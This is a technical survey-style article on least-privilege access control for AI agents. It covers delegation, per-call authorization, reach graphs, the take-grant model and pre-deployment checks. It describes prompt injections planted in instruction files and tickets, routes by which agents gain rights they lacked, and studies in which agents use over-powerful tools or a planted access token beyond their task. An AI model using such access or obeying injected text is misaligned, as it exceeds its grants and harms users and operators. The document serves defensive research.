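Ceiling:      read project/**   write src/**   run pytest, mypy src/
Test runner:  read tests/**                    run pytest
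```

The test runner may follow the planted instruction and try to write the key, but it has no write capability, so the system refuses.

Bouras and colleagues compared CapScope with three alternatives. They used five small Python projects with one bug each, tested the injection in five locations, and ran every combination three times, for 75 runs in each of the four conditions and 300 in total.

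| Condition | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One generated policy for each task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list made almost no difference because it blocked familiar hazards such as deleting whole folders, while the injected instructions were for ordinary actions inside the project that were unnecessary for the repair. The per-task policy removed some of those actions, and separate lists for the sub-agents removed most of the rest. The model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, so the improvement came from the check and not from better judgement by the model.

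All three successful injections came from `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues describe two ways an injection can succeed. A sub-agent's grant may be wider than its task requires, such as a whole folder instead of one file. The injected text may also influence what the orchestrator grants the sub-agent, as long as the grant stays within the ceiling.

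CapScope failed to complete seven repairs. In two, the ceiling lacked the necessary write access. In another two, the test runner worked out the correct edit, but the edit was never passed to the sub-agent that could make it. The last three runs repaired the bug but ran out of time. Missing permissions therefore explain only two of the failures, but the long running times are also a drawback. Agents often repeated a refused call, and each attempt took another model turn.

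The experiment used five small projects and one model. It gives good reason to expect the same ranking elsewhere, but not the same ratio. Some risks also remain. An agent allowed to read one file and write another can copy data between them. `pytest` runs the project's own code, which may do things the test runner couldn't request directly. Search commands can read files outside an agent's read scope. The sandbox still has to contain both `pytest` and search commands.

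### Attenuation along a chain of agents

When one agent delegates to another, attenuation means that it may pass on a narrower version of its grant but never a wider one. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) states the rule in terms of sets. If agent 1 delegates to agent 2, and so on down to agent *k*, then

*C_k ⊆ C_{k−1} ⊆ … ⊆ C_1*,

where *C_i* is the set of capabilities that agent *i* holds. However long the chain, the last agent can't hold anything that the first one lacked.

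The symbol ⊆ also allows the two sets to be equal, so an agent that passes on all of its access still obeys the rule. Attenuation stops access from growing, but someone still has to remove any excess.

The kind of credential determines how easily an agent can narrow the access it delegates. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes a user with access to a company's projects and its personnel data. A JSON Web Token, a common type of signed token, can't change after signing, so an orchestrator that delegates project work has to hand over the whole token, which also grants access to the personnel data. A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict further without contacting the issuer. The orchestrator limits the macaroon to projects and passes it to a manager agent, which limits it to reading and passes it to a database agent.

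Recording who delegated to whom doesn't narrow access. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth token exchange, a standard way to trade one access token for another, can list every party in the delegation chain but doesn't itself compute a narrower scope at each hand-over. An auditor could therefore find a complete and accurate chain in which every agent had full access.

Systems also differ in what they narrow. In AgentCap, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, designed for agents that call tools through MCP, a delegated token must satisfy

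*a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d*.

Here *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls allowed, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed, and the primed values belong to the recipient. The action and resource have to stay the same, so an agent with write access to a folder can't use this rule to delegate write access to one file in it. CapScope can narrow access this way, but its capabilities last for the whole session and allow unlimited calls. An operator who wants both kinds of narrowing would have to combine the two designs.

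CapScope also departs from the strict rule by letting a read-only orchestrator give a sub-agent write access, provided that the task's ceiling includes it. The orchestrator, which reads the most untrusted text, can then do its job without write access.

The owner of the data may want a say in how much access is passed on, but in most capability systems the holder alone decides. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which deals with data that organisations share with each other, lets the owner set a ceiling on every sub-agent's access and lets the holder narrow that access further. But the ceiling covers only what a sub-agent can obtain for itself. If the parent agent has read a payroll file, it can copy the contents into the sub-agent's instructions.

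*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds broad agreement that each hand-over should narrow access, but calls it a "shared design intuition" among a few early sources. There is less agreement on who should choose the narrower grant. Models often choose badly. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a precision of only 35.4% when deciding which files its sub-agents could use. Training on verified example runs, which another model had produced by following step-by-step procedures, raised this to 59.5%. If precision has its usual meaning, about two fifths of the file access that the trained model granted was still unnecessary. Leading models also withhold access that a task needs, according to earlier findings reported in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026).

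### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

A sub-agent with the right tools can still call one of them with the wrong values. An agent that issues refunds needs the refund tool, but that doesn't mean it should be allowed to send $20,000 to an account named in an email. The 2026 survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* therefore distinguishes the tools an agent can invoke from the effects it has authority to produce.

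Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for this distinction in three software packages for building agents. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general frameworks, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to a payment service. Mellafe Zuvic examined whether each package, by default, checks the values in a model's call against a policy before the call runs and refuses the call if the check fails.

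LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all limit which tools the agent can see, but none checks by default whether the agent is allowed to use a tool with the specific values the model supplies. LangChain and LlamaIndex run the tool the model names with those values. They may check that an account number has the right format, but not that the agent is allowed to pay that account. Developers can add human approval. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and supports restricted keys, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

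The audit covered public source code at fixed versions, and Stripe's remote server may make further checks. The gap is a default that leaves the work to the developer, much as AWS leaves access controls to its customers, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't describe it as a vulnerability in the packages.

ScopeGate, the control that Mellafe Zuvic proposes, sits between the model and the tools and takes each call through a fixed sequence:

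1. If the tool isn't in the operator's policy, refuse.
2. If the policy lists approved values for an argument, such as a payout account, and the call has a different value, refuse.
3. If the tool moves money, refuse unless the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
4. If the policy requires an idempotency key, an identifier that helps stop the same request from taking effect twice, refuse unless the trusted part of the system has supplied one.
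5. Allow the call only if it has passed every check, and refuse if any check produces an error.

The policy must come from the operator and never from anything the model wrote. Otherwise an injection that changes the payout account in the call could also add that account to the approved list.

In the tests, ScopeGate refused all 48 calls that Mellafe Zuvic had written to get around it. Another model then spent 40 rounds trying to do the same, with the reason for each refusal as feedback. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. The other 11 rounds produced malformed output or harmless calls. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test, but ten is a small sample. A control that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow ten in a row about one time in 18.

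The first set of tests also exposed a bug in an earlier prototype. Some programming operations return NaN ("not a number"), and any comparison with it comes out false. The prototype tested the amount with a simple comparison, and NaN passed. A rule that refuses amounts greater than the ceiling lets NaN through because "NaN is greater than the ceiling" is false. The corrected rule follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults by defining acceptable amounts and refusing everything else.

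ScopeGate checks only the arguments that the policy mentions, and it applies the ceiling to each payment, not to their total. It would allow an undeserved refund to an approved account if the amount were below the ceiling.

AgentCap can catch some of these cases because it takes the session into account. If a call meets the policy, AgentCap issues a short-lived token for it, and a gateway checks the token before the tool runs. In the paper's banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds, covers one call, and requires the agent to hold a valid permission to check the balance. The recipient must also appear in a source the operator trusts, such as the user's request. AgentCap rejects a recipient whose name comes only from a document the agent has read.

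Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of simulated tasks with prompt injections:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Fall in completed tasks when there is no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
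| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

These results come from single runs. The authors finalized the policies before the evaluation, but they wrote the AgentDojo policies with the benchmark's user tasks in front of them. An operator who has to write a policy without knowing the tasks should expect more refusals or more gaps. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o succeeded through such gaps, where the policy left an argument unprotected or a source of text unlabeled. Others aimed only to make the model write something, which no check on tools can prevent.

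### Do finer grants cause more errors and refusals?

More lists mean more entries to get wrong, and a missing entry stops work. Noyan's results partly support this objection. At the same 23% rate, a company running 1,000 tasks a day would have 230 that lacked a permission they needed. Its staff would face the same pressure as the administrators Xu and colleagues studied, who often granted too much. If the staff respond by widening the permanent ceiling, the company may have more excess access than under a sensible set of roles. A temporary addition for one task does less damage because it ends with the task. CapScope allows this by letting a person approve a single extra capability.

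Finer policies also allow new kinds of mistake. In AgentCap's customer-service policy, no agent could obtain the permission to delete customers, because the rule that set its prerequisite conflicted with a rule against holding certain permissions together. A plain list of grants can't contain that error. AgentCap's analysis tool found the conflict by comparing the rules.

How much work a system refuses depends at least as much on how it produces its grants as on how fine they are. CapScope completed 68 repairs, the same number as the coarser policy for the whole task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attack, AgentCap completed 78.35% of tasks, while Progent, in which a model writes the policy for each task, completed 68.04%. Progent's policies often allowed only the values the model had anticipated, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. For protected arguments, AgentCap accepted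 any value that a trusted source supported.

*SkillScope* (2026) makes a similar comparison for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Deleting the excessive actions prevented many legitimate tasks from finishing. SkillScope instead made the actions available only when the current task required them. All 249 legitimate tasks still worked, and the number of task sequences that triggered excessive actions fell from 249 to 27.

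No generator can remove all uncertainty, because a task may have more than one smallest sufficient set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found this for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. The alternatives always allowed different operations, so the choice between them affects security. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

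Leaving the wider tools in place is easier, but it relies on the agent to pick the narrowest one that works. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that in an earlier test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, six chose a tool with more privilege than necessary over 30% of the time. Benchmarks that count only successful attacks and completed tasks wouldn't reveal this, so *Ajar* (2026) also measures how much privilege a defence leaves open.

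An operator doesn't have to use the finest level everywhere. The GitHub figures suggest that splitting up permission to read public data gains little. Dividing a broad permission such as `database_read` could remove a large part of the risk. The most useful divisions separate access to untrusted text from the power to write, send or pay.

For the billing-support agent, this could mean two sub-agents, one that reads tickets and looks up accounts but can't write anything, and another that can write only to the billing drafts folder. A per-call check would compare the account number in each lookup with the customer number that the ticket system recorded, and ignore any number in the text of the ticket. Instructions injected into a ticket could then no longer make the agent fetch another customer's details or write to the folder that feeds the help site. They could still lead to a draft that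 promises the customer an undeserved refund, because none of these grants limits the content of a draft.

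## Working out what an excess grant exposes

The 127 excess pairs of the billing-support agent cover only what the agent can do with its own calls, but other software may act on those calls. If the agent can start a report service, and the service can read the payroll table, the agent may obtain payroll figures without a grant for payroll data. To find what an excess grant exposes, a reviewer has to work out the agent's reach, meaning everything it can read or affect through its grants, including through the services and agents that act for it.

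### Tracing reach as a graph

Reach is easiest to trace on a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each agent, service and resource is a point, and each grant is an arrow from its holder to the resource, with the action as its label. Suppose the company gives the billing-support agent one more grant, the right to call a report service:

```
billing-support agent   --read-->    accounts table
billing-support agent   --call-->    report service
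report service          --read-->    200 finance tables
report service          --write-->   shared/exports
```

The reviewer starts at the agent and notes every pair on its arrows. Where an arrow leads to something that can act, such as a service or another agent, the reviewer goes there and does the same, and stops when no new point turns up. In symbols, let *D(v)* be the pairs that *v* holds directly, and let *C(a)* contain agent *a*, everything it can call, everything those can call in turn, and so on. Then

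*Reach(a) = the union of D(v) over all v in C(a)*.

The new grant adds one pair to the agent's own list and another 201 to its reach.

That figure is an upper bound. A report service exposes all 200 tables if it accepts any query, but only one number if all it returns is last month's total. Cloudflare's chat-room binding is similarly narrow. A service may also check its caller's rights before answering. A reviewer who can't establish what the service offers, or whose rights it checks, should keep the full figure of 201.

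The arrows should come from the policies in force, with every wildcard expanded into names. Reviewers are most likely to miss the services' arrows, because a service's role is usually defined in another team's configuration.

### Services that act with their own authority

A deployment pipeline is a service that tests and installs new code, and it often holds production credentials because installation requires them. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a development agent that runs in a sandboxed container and is allowed to start such a pipeline. The agent has no production access of its own, but it can write scripts that the pipeline then runs with production credentials. Goel describes this as privilege amplification, and it requires no software vulnerability.

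Goel also ran a small experiment with an agent built on GPT-5.1. In one scenario the agent could run pipeline scripts that exposed secrets, and a secret leaked in all ten runs. With a policy check on the scripts, no secret leaked in ten further runs, and the agent still finished its task every time. The experiment used one model and an invented scenario, so it can't establish a leak rate for real deployments. It does suggest putting a check at the entrance to the pipeline, where the agent gains the pipeline's broader authority.

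Other services, including AgentCore's code interpreters, have the same property. The property also applies to network access. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a permitted internal service had wider network access than the sandbox.

People belong on the graph too. Goel gives the example of a company assistant that works under enterprise credentials, so employees can ask it for source code they have no permission to open. An arrow from the employee to the assistant and another from the assistant to the code show this access. Goel suggests limiting the assistant's token to the permissions of the person asking. Tokens then take more work to manage, and narrow ones make some tasks awkward.

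### The take-grant model

On some platforms the arrows can change while agents run, because agents can pass grants to each other. The reviewer then has to determine whether any sequence of permitted moves could give a particular agent a particular right. Researchers studied this problem for operating systems in the 1970s. In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) warned that simple-looking protection rules may interact in extremely complex ways, and that informal arguments often overlook what an adversary can exploit.

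The take-grant model came out of this work. It divides the points of the graph into subjects, which can act, and objects, which can't. Agents and services are subjects, while tables and folders are objects. Besides ordinary rights such as read and write, an arrow can carry two special ones. A take right lets its holder copy rights from the point at the other end, and a grant right lets its holder give rights to that point. Four rules change the graph, and the point *x* that applies a rule must be a subject:

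| Rule | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take | *x* has a take right over *y*, and *y* has right *α* over *z* | *x* gains *α* over *z* |
| Grant | *x* has a grant right over *y*, and *x* has right *α* over *z* | *y* gains *α* over *z* |
| Create | None | *x* makes a new point and holds any rights it likes over it |
| Remove | *x* has rights over *y* | *x* gives up some or all of them |

On an agent platform, an orchestrator that can pass bindings to a sub-agent has a grant right over that sub-agent. An agent that can read another agent's stored credentials has a take right over the other agent.

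The rules have consequences that are hard to see in advance. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives an example that translates easily. An orchestrator has a grant right over a sub-agent, so it can give the sub-agent things but can't take anything from it. The sub-agent can read a payroll table, and the orchestrator can't. Four moves change that:

1. The orchestrator creates a mailbox, with take and grant rights over it.
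2. It gives the sub-agent a grant right over the mailbox.
3. The sub-agent puts its right to read the payroll table into the mailbox.
4. The orchestrator takes that right out.

The orchestrator ends up with access it lacked, even though every step obeys attenuation, since no one passes on more than they hold. The sub-agent has to cooperate, but a prompt injection might make it do so if it reads text from strangers. The mailbox also has to be able to hold working grants. A store that holds only text would block the transfer, unless the grant is itself text, such as an access token.

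### Why a computer can answer the question quickly

We can work out whether a subject could ever gain a right over an existing resource by checking paths in the present graph. No rule produces such a right unless some point already holds it. Rights also move only along take and grant arrows, so a new mailbox can help carry a right between two connected subjects but can't connect parts of the graph that had no connection. This means we don't have to search every possible sequence of moves, which would never end because the create rule lets subjects keep adding new points.

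If every point is a subject, *p* can obtain a right over *q* exactly when some subject already holds that right and a chain of take or grant arrows joins *p* to the holder. The arrows can point either way, because two cooperating subjects can use the mailbox trick to pass rights in either direction.

Objects complicate this, since a folder in the middle of the chain can't cooperate. Bishop, in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, proves a version for the general case. If *p* doesn't already have the right, it can obtain it exactly when some point holds it and a sequence of subjects *u₁, …, uₘ* satisfies all of these conditions:

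- *uₘ* is the holder, or can collect the right from the holder by following take arrows.
- *u₁* is *p*, or can deliver the right to *p* along a path of take arrows that ends in a grant arrow.
- A path joins each subject to the next, and its arrows follow one of a few patterns that let a right cross.

A program can check these conditions by visiting each point and arrow in the graph a limited number of times. The running time is therefore linear, so a graph twice the size takes about twice as long. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) describes a method of this kind. If the company's ten agents held 130 pairs each, the graph would have 1,300 arrows, which a modern computer can handle easily.

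The test assumes that every subject cooperates, which may seem too pessimistic for a company's own software. Snyder therefore also asked when a subject can steal a right, which means obtaining it without any original holder giving it away. An agent that lacks the right can steal it exactly when it could obtain a take right over some holder. So an operator who wants to protect the payroll table should look for ways to obtain the credentials of the agents that can read it.

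Snyder also shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must act before a right can spread to a given point. On an agent platform, this is roughly the number of agents an attacker would have to steer. But one injected message can travel from agent to agent along with the work, so the attacker may not have to steer each agent separately.

### When no algorithm can answer it

The question can be answered quickly for take-grant because its rules are few and fixed. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had studied a far more general system, in which the designer can choose the rules for changing rights, and proved that the question is then undecidable. As Snyder reports the result, no algorithm can decide, for every protection graph and set of rules, whether a particular right will ever appear. This is because the rules can be rich enough to simulate a computer. A designer could write them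 so that the dangerous right appears only if a certain program finishes, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will finish.

It is easy to read too much into this. The proof rules out one checker that is always right about every conceivable set of rules, but a particular platform may still be easy to analyse. Researchers developed take-grant in response to the proof, to see what they could decide once they had fixed the rules. What matters for a real platform is who can change the grants while agents run:

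| What can change during a run | What a reviewer can work out |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because only the operator edits grants between runs | Reach, by searching a fixed graph |
| Agents pass on existing grants under the take-grant rules | Every right that could spread, in linear time |
| Agents trigger custom code that issues new grants by rules of its own | Possibly no complete answer, but a safe overestimate |

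If nobody can create new agents or resources, the number of possible arrangements is finite, so a program could in principle try them all, though there may be far too many to try in practice.

An agent that can edit permission policies belongs in the last row. The reviewer can still get a usable answer by counting everything those edits could grant as part of the agent's reach, which will often be the whole account. It's usually better to remove the agent's right to edit policies, because an otherwise intractable question then becomes a path search.

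Take-grant also overestimates exposure, because its arrows have no expiry dates or argument values. An agent that may pay one approved account for the next 30 seconds gets the same arrow as an agent that may pay anyone indefinitely. Operators who rely on per-call authorization will therefore see alarms for transfers that their checks would stop. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis that applied the model to an existing computer system, concludes that the model can find security flaws in such systems with the proper extensions.

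### Pairs of grants that together move data

Information can reach a user without any change in rights. In Bishop's example, someone shows a user a document that the user has no authority to read.

Bishop handles this with a separate set of rules. They add implicit arrows, which mark where information could flow and which nobody can use to pass on rights. Under the pass rule, if a subject can read *z* and write to *x*, the graph gains an implicit read arrow from *x* to *z*. One of the billing-support agent's 24 unneeded tables contains customers' orders, and one of its 39 unneeded drafts folders feeds the public help site, so the rule applies directly:

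```
Granted:   billing-support agent   --read-->    orders table
Granted:   billing-support agent   --write-->   public drafts folder
Implicit:  public drafts folder    ..read..>    orders table
```

The help site may now be exposing orders to anyone who reads it. A reviewer who checks each grant separately could reasonably approve both, since many agents need to read orders and many need to write drafts.

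The two grants can belong to different agents. When one subject writes to a shared place and another reads from it, Bishop's post rule adds an implicit read arrow from the reader to the writer. If one agent can read payroll and write to a queue, and a second agent can read the queue and send email, payroll data can leave the company even though neither agent could leak it alone. Splitting an agent into a reader and a writer has the same weakness, because the reader has to pass its findings to the writer. The split protects data only if everything the reader can see is safe to send to the writer's destinations.

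In the model, Bishop assumes that information has moved wherever it could. This assumption suits language models because an agent may summarise or translate what it has read before writing it elsewhere, and a search of the output for copied text would then miss the transfer.

An agent can also gain rights by reading information. Bishop describes a capability as permissions encoded as information, and an access token saved in a file fits that description. Permission to read the file works like a take right, because the agent gets whatever access the token gives. The graph should therefore include an arrow for every credential stored where an agent can read it. Cloudflare's bindings avoid the problem because the key stays outside the sandbox.

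The number of possible flows grows much faster than the number of grants. The billing-support agent can read 65 resources (40 queues and 25 tables) and write to 65 (25 tables and 40 folders), so there are 4,200 possible flows from one resource to a different one. With only its three required pairs, the agent would have two possible flows. 4,200 flows are too many to review individually, but if the operator labels each resource with the people who may see its contents, a program can flag every flow whose destination has a wider audience than its source.

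### Weighing the excess

A plain count doesn't show an operator which of 127 excess pairs to remove first, because it gives equal weight to reading a ticket queue and erasing customer accounts. A simple improvement is to weight each pair by whether its action can be reversed, here 1 if it can and 9 if it can't, a ratio borrowed from research on testing agents. Suppose the company can delete an unwanted draft but can't restore a table row the agent has overwritten. A read changes nothing, so it counts as reversible.

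| Excess pairs | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read other ticket queues | 39 | 1 | 39 |
| Read other tables | 24 | 1 | 24 |
| Write to tables | 25 | 9 | 225 |
| Write to other drafts folders | 39 | 1 | 39 |
| Total | 127 | | 327 |

Removing the 25 table writes cuts the count by only 20%, to 102, but cuts the weight by 69%. The change is also easy because the agent's task never involves writing to a table and the operator can remove one verb everywhere. The exact ratio matters little for this decision, since the table writes would still make up 42% of the total weight if each had a weight of 3 instead of 9.

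Adding up the weights understates the exposure when grants can be combined. Reading the orders table has a weight of 1, and so does writing to the public folder. Together they add 2 to a total of 327, although an agent with both grants can publish every customer's orders. Removing the agent's permission to write to tables does not prevent this leak.

Calling the action "reversible" is part of the problem, because the company can delete the draft but can't recall what visitors have already copied. A weight based only on the action can't reflect this harm, which depends on where the data came from and who can see it afterwards.

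The two methods rank the right to write to the public folder very differently. It is one of 127 pairs and accounts for 0.3% of the weight, so an operator working down the weighted list would reach it late. On the graph, it is the last arrow in 65 possible flows, one from each resource the agent can read. Removing it cuts off all of them, unless another service copies material into that folder. The operator should remove the table writes because of their weight and the public folder write because of its position on the graph, and then trace the graph again.

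### How often agents use access they don't need

Reach describes what an agent could do. Four studies from 2026 measured how often agents actually use access they don't need, and the results range from rarely to nearly always.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ordinary requests about email, online shopping and files. Each subject area had 20 skills and 56 to 62 tools, at five levels of privilege that the models couldn't see. In 600 requests, the model had to choose a skill, and it failed if it picked one more powerful than the request needed. In another 1,543, the model was given a skill with written limits and had to choose the tools. Failure rates across the models ranged from 35.5% to 52.7% for skills and from 45.2% to 66.6% for tools.

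How often models chose the wrong skill depended heavily on the wording of the request. They chose it 3.3% to 16.7% of the time when the request made the necessary authority fairly explicit, and 75.3% to 87.3% of the time when it hinted at a broader scope than the task needed.

These rates don't directly measure dangerous actions. In the second task, any tool outside the smallest sufficient set counted as excess privilege, so an unnecessary look-up counted as much as a bulk deletion. The failures also included empty or unreadable answers, which made up 22.8 percentage points of the 66.6% for GPT-5.4. Li and colleagues designed the more powerful tools to need fewer details from the model, so they were more convenient to choose. This is often true of real tools too. For example, a tool that exports everything is easier to call than one that needs a customer number and a date.

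In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents, six of which often chose needlessly powerful tools. Each of the 544 simulated scenarios offered three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, and every tool could do the whole job. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, used a higher-privilege tool too early in 64.9% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. A stricter test gave lower rates for some models.

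Yang and colleagues made the lower-privilege tools fail occasionally with temporary faults such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An excess grant may therefore go unused for months until a slow database leads the agent to use it. An instruction to prefer narrow tools helped, but less so after repeated failures.

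Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash appear in both studies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 56.8% of the tool choices in FORTIS but stayed below 10% in the other test. Gemini 3 Flash failed 61.2% in FORTIS, and its rate in the other test was between 13% and 25% in every subject area. Because the models were the same, much of the gap must come from differences between the tests, including how many tools they offered, how convenient the powerful ones were and what counted as a failure.

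Both studies used ordinary tasks without an attacker. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) added prompt injections to ordinary requests. Its test system, GrantBox, connected four models to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for cloud systems, databases and personal data. The injections succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that choose each step after seeing the previous result, and 79.05% of the time against agents that plan first. Planning lowered the injections' success rate for three of the models but raised it slightly for DeepSeek-v3.

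Zhang and colleagues added no defences and used a model to disguise each malicious request as a plausible part of the work. The rates therefore show what happens when an unprotected agent that already holds the necessary tools receives a well-written injection. They do not measure how often agents receive such injections.

The lowest rates come from *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), a November preprint that tested four coding agents. Three of the agents faced four deliberate boundaries: a refused web address with a forbidden alternative beside it, a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction and a planted software package. For the first three boundaries, a filter that Dhuri calls a gate blocked forbidden requests to a mock service. The agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate. All five attempts came from OpenCode, an open coding agent running a DeepSeek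 model, and the gate blocked every one.

Dhuri wanted to know whether a file of written rules changes this behaviour, but an error in the run script spoiled the comparison at the first three boundaries. The script was supposed to run agents with the rules file and with no file, both with and without the gate, but it ran them only with the gate. The only ungated runs at these boundaries used a neutral file with no relevant rules, so the study can't show whether the rules file changes what agents do there without a gate. In those 45 ungated runs, the forbidden request reached the mock service seven times, and the service refused it three times. The package boundary had no gate in any run, and no agent added the planted package in the 30 runs with the rules file or with no file.

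The samples are also small. Claude Code made no attempt in its 30 gated runs, but an agent that tried in 5% of runs would still have about a one-in-five chance of making no attempt in 30.

In the runs with the destructive shortcut, Dhuri had left a powerful access token in a file that the task didn't require. Without a rules file, OpenCode used the token in all five runs. With the rules file, which told it not to use credentials it hadn't been given for the task, OpenCode tried to use the token in one of five runs, and the gate blocked the request. Dhuri's set-up also contained an accidental excess grant, because it left API keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment. One agent printed all four keys while listing its settings, but no agent used another company's key.

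The results vary partly because the tests and agents differed. GrantBox used carefully disguised attacks, while most of Dhuri's tests offered a temptation without an attacker. Dhuri also tested complete coding products, at least two of them with newer models than those in GrantBox, so better models or better surrounding software may account for part of the gap.

The most important difference for a reviewer is whether anything marked the access as off limits. Dhuri's agents met a refusal, a note that said "do not use" or a request that looked suspicious. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the powerful tools were listed among the available tools, with neutral descriptions. An excess grant is much more like the second situation. The billing-support agent gets no refusal or warning when it opens the orders table, so Dhuri's low rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so.

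## Checking grants before deployment

The platform may not refuse or warn when an agent uses an excess grant, so it makes sense to remove the excess before the agent first runs. A reviewer can find the written grants, search them for suspicious patterns, compare them with the agent's code, and have a solver compare them with another policy. Each check usually takes more preparation than the one before, though a cloud provider may already offer the solver comparison as a service.

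### Finding the grants

Reviewers can't check grants that aren't written down, and configuration files for coding agents rarely declare any. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) searched 10,008 public GitHub repositories for files that configure agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Only 31 of 6,145 such files (0.5%) declared explicit permissions, compared with 8,158 of 24,436 GitHub Actions workflow files (33.4%) in the same collection.

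The 0.5% figure is rough. Agent files have no common syntax for permissions, so Madatha used text patterns to search for permission declarations. This produced 37 matches, six of which Madatha excluded by hand as false. (The paper's methods section gives 19 matches instead of 37.) Madatha calls the result "indicative" because a few missed declarations would change it noticeably. The contrast with workflow files would probably remain, since even if the patterns had missed nine out of ten declarations, the true share would be only about 5%.

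Many of these files are plain-language instructions, where few people would think to list permissions. The agent's real limits may be in the platform's settings or in the role it runs under. A reviewer therefore has to collect the grants from sources such as the role's policies, the bindings, the tool servers the agent connects to, and the network setting. The reviewer also has to note a missing network setting, because the default may be open access.

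Credentials in files belong there too, because a working credential in a file that the agent can read is a grant that appears in no policy. Madatha's scan found text that looked like a credential in the configuration files of 318 repositories (3.2%), but Madatha has not yet checked a sample of the matches by hand.

The reviewer should also note which component enforces each limit. According to Madatha, Claude Code rejects tools outside an agent's declared list, while Codex and Windsurf enforced such lists little or not at all in June 2026. On those two products, a list of permitted tools in the agent's file might not restrict the agent.

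### Pattern rules

Once the grants are in one list, a short script can search it for warning signs. A company might start with four rules, where "ask" means that deployment waits until someone gives a reason:

```
1. Block   every action on every resource
2. Ask     any other asterisk
3. Ask     permission to write, delete or send
4. Block   a role generated by a set-up tool, in production
```

Suppose the operator of the billing-support agent wrote its 130 pairs as three lines:

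```
read          tickets/*         rule 2
read, write   accounts-db/*     rules 2 and 3
write         drafts/*          rules 2 and 3
```

The script flags all three. After the operator cuts the grants to the three required pairs, rule 3 still flags `write drafts/billing`. Someone can record that as an exception, since writing drafts is the agent's job. The exception should name both the agent and the folder, because a general exception for drafts folders would also cover the one that feeds the public help site.

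It is hard to know how strict the rules should be. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) counts wildcards in 789 open-source serverless applications. These applications consist of small functions that the cloud service AWS Lambda runs on demand, and each function acts under a role.

| Pattern in the policy | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wildcard in a resource name | 630 | 79.8% |
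| Wildcard in an action | 184 | 23.3% |
| Both kinds | 166 | 21.0% |
| Every action on every resource | 7 | 0.9% |

A rule blocking every resource wildcard would have stopped four out of five of these applications, and their developers would soon have looked for a way around it. Blocking only the last pattern would have stopped seven applications, and each block would have been justified.

Rules can also compare an agent's tools with its stated purpose. In Madatha's Rel(AI)Build system, each agent belongs to one of five tiers, from read-only to orchestrator. If a read-only agent's definition includes a shell, installation fails with an error. The rules rejected all 15 faulty definitions in a test, but Madatha had written those definitions to break the rules and says the result is no evidence of how well the rules work in practice. The orchestrator tier allows every tool, so the company has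 to control who can assign that tier.

Pattern rules miss any excess permissions that look ordinary. If the operator had listed all 25 tables by name with read access, none of the four rules would have flagged the grant. Yeboah-Duako and Datta also estimated that 376 applications had permissions they didn't need. Based on their percentages, about 109 of these had a wildcard in an action. The other 267 or so listed every unnecessary action by name or through a ready-made bundle, so a search for action wildcards would have missed them.

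### Comparing grants with code

To find that kind of excess, the reviewer needs an estimate of the required access *R*. A conventional program's code provides one, because it contains every call the program can make.

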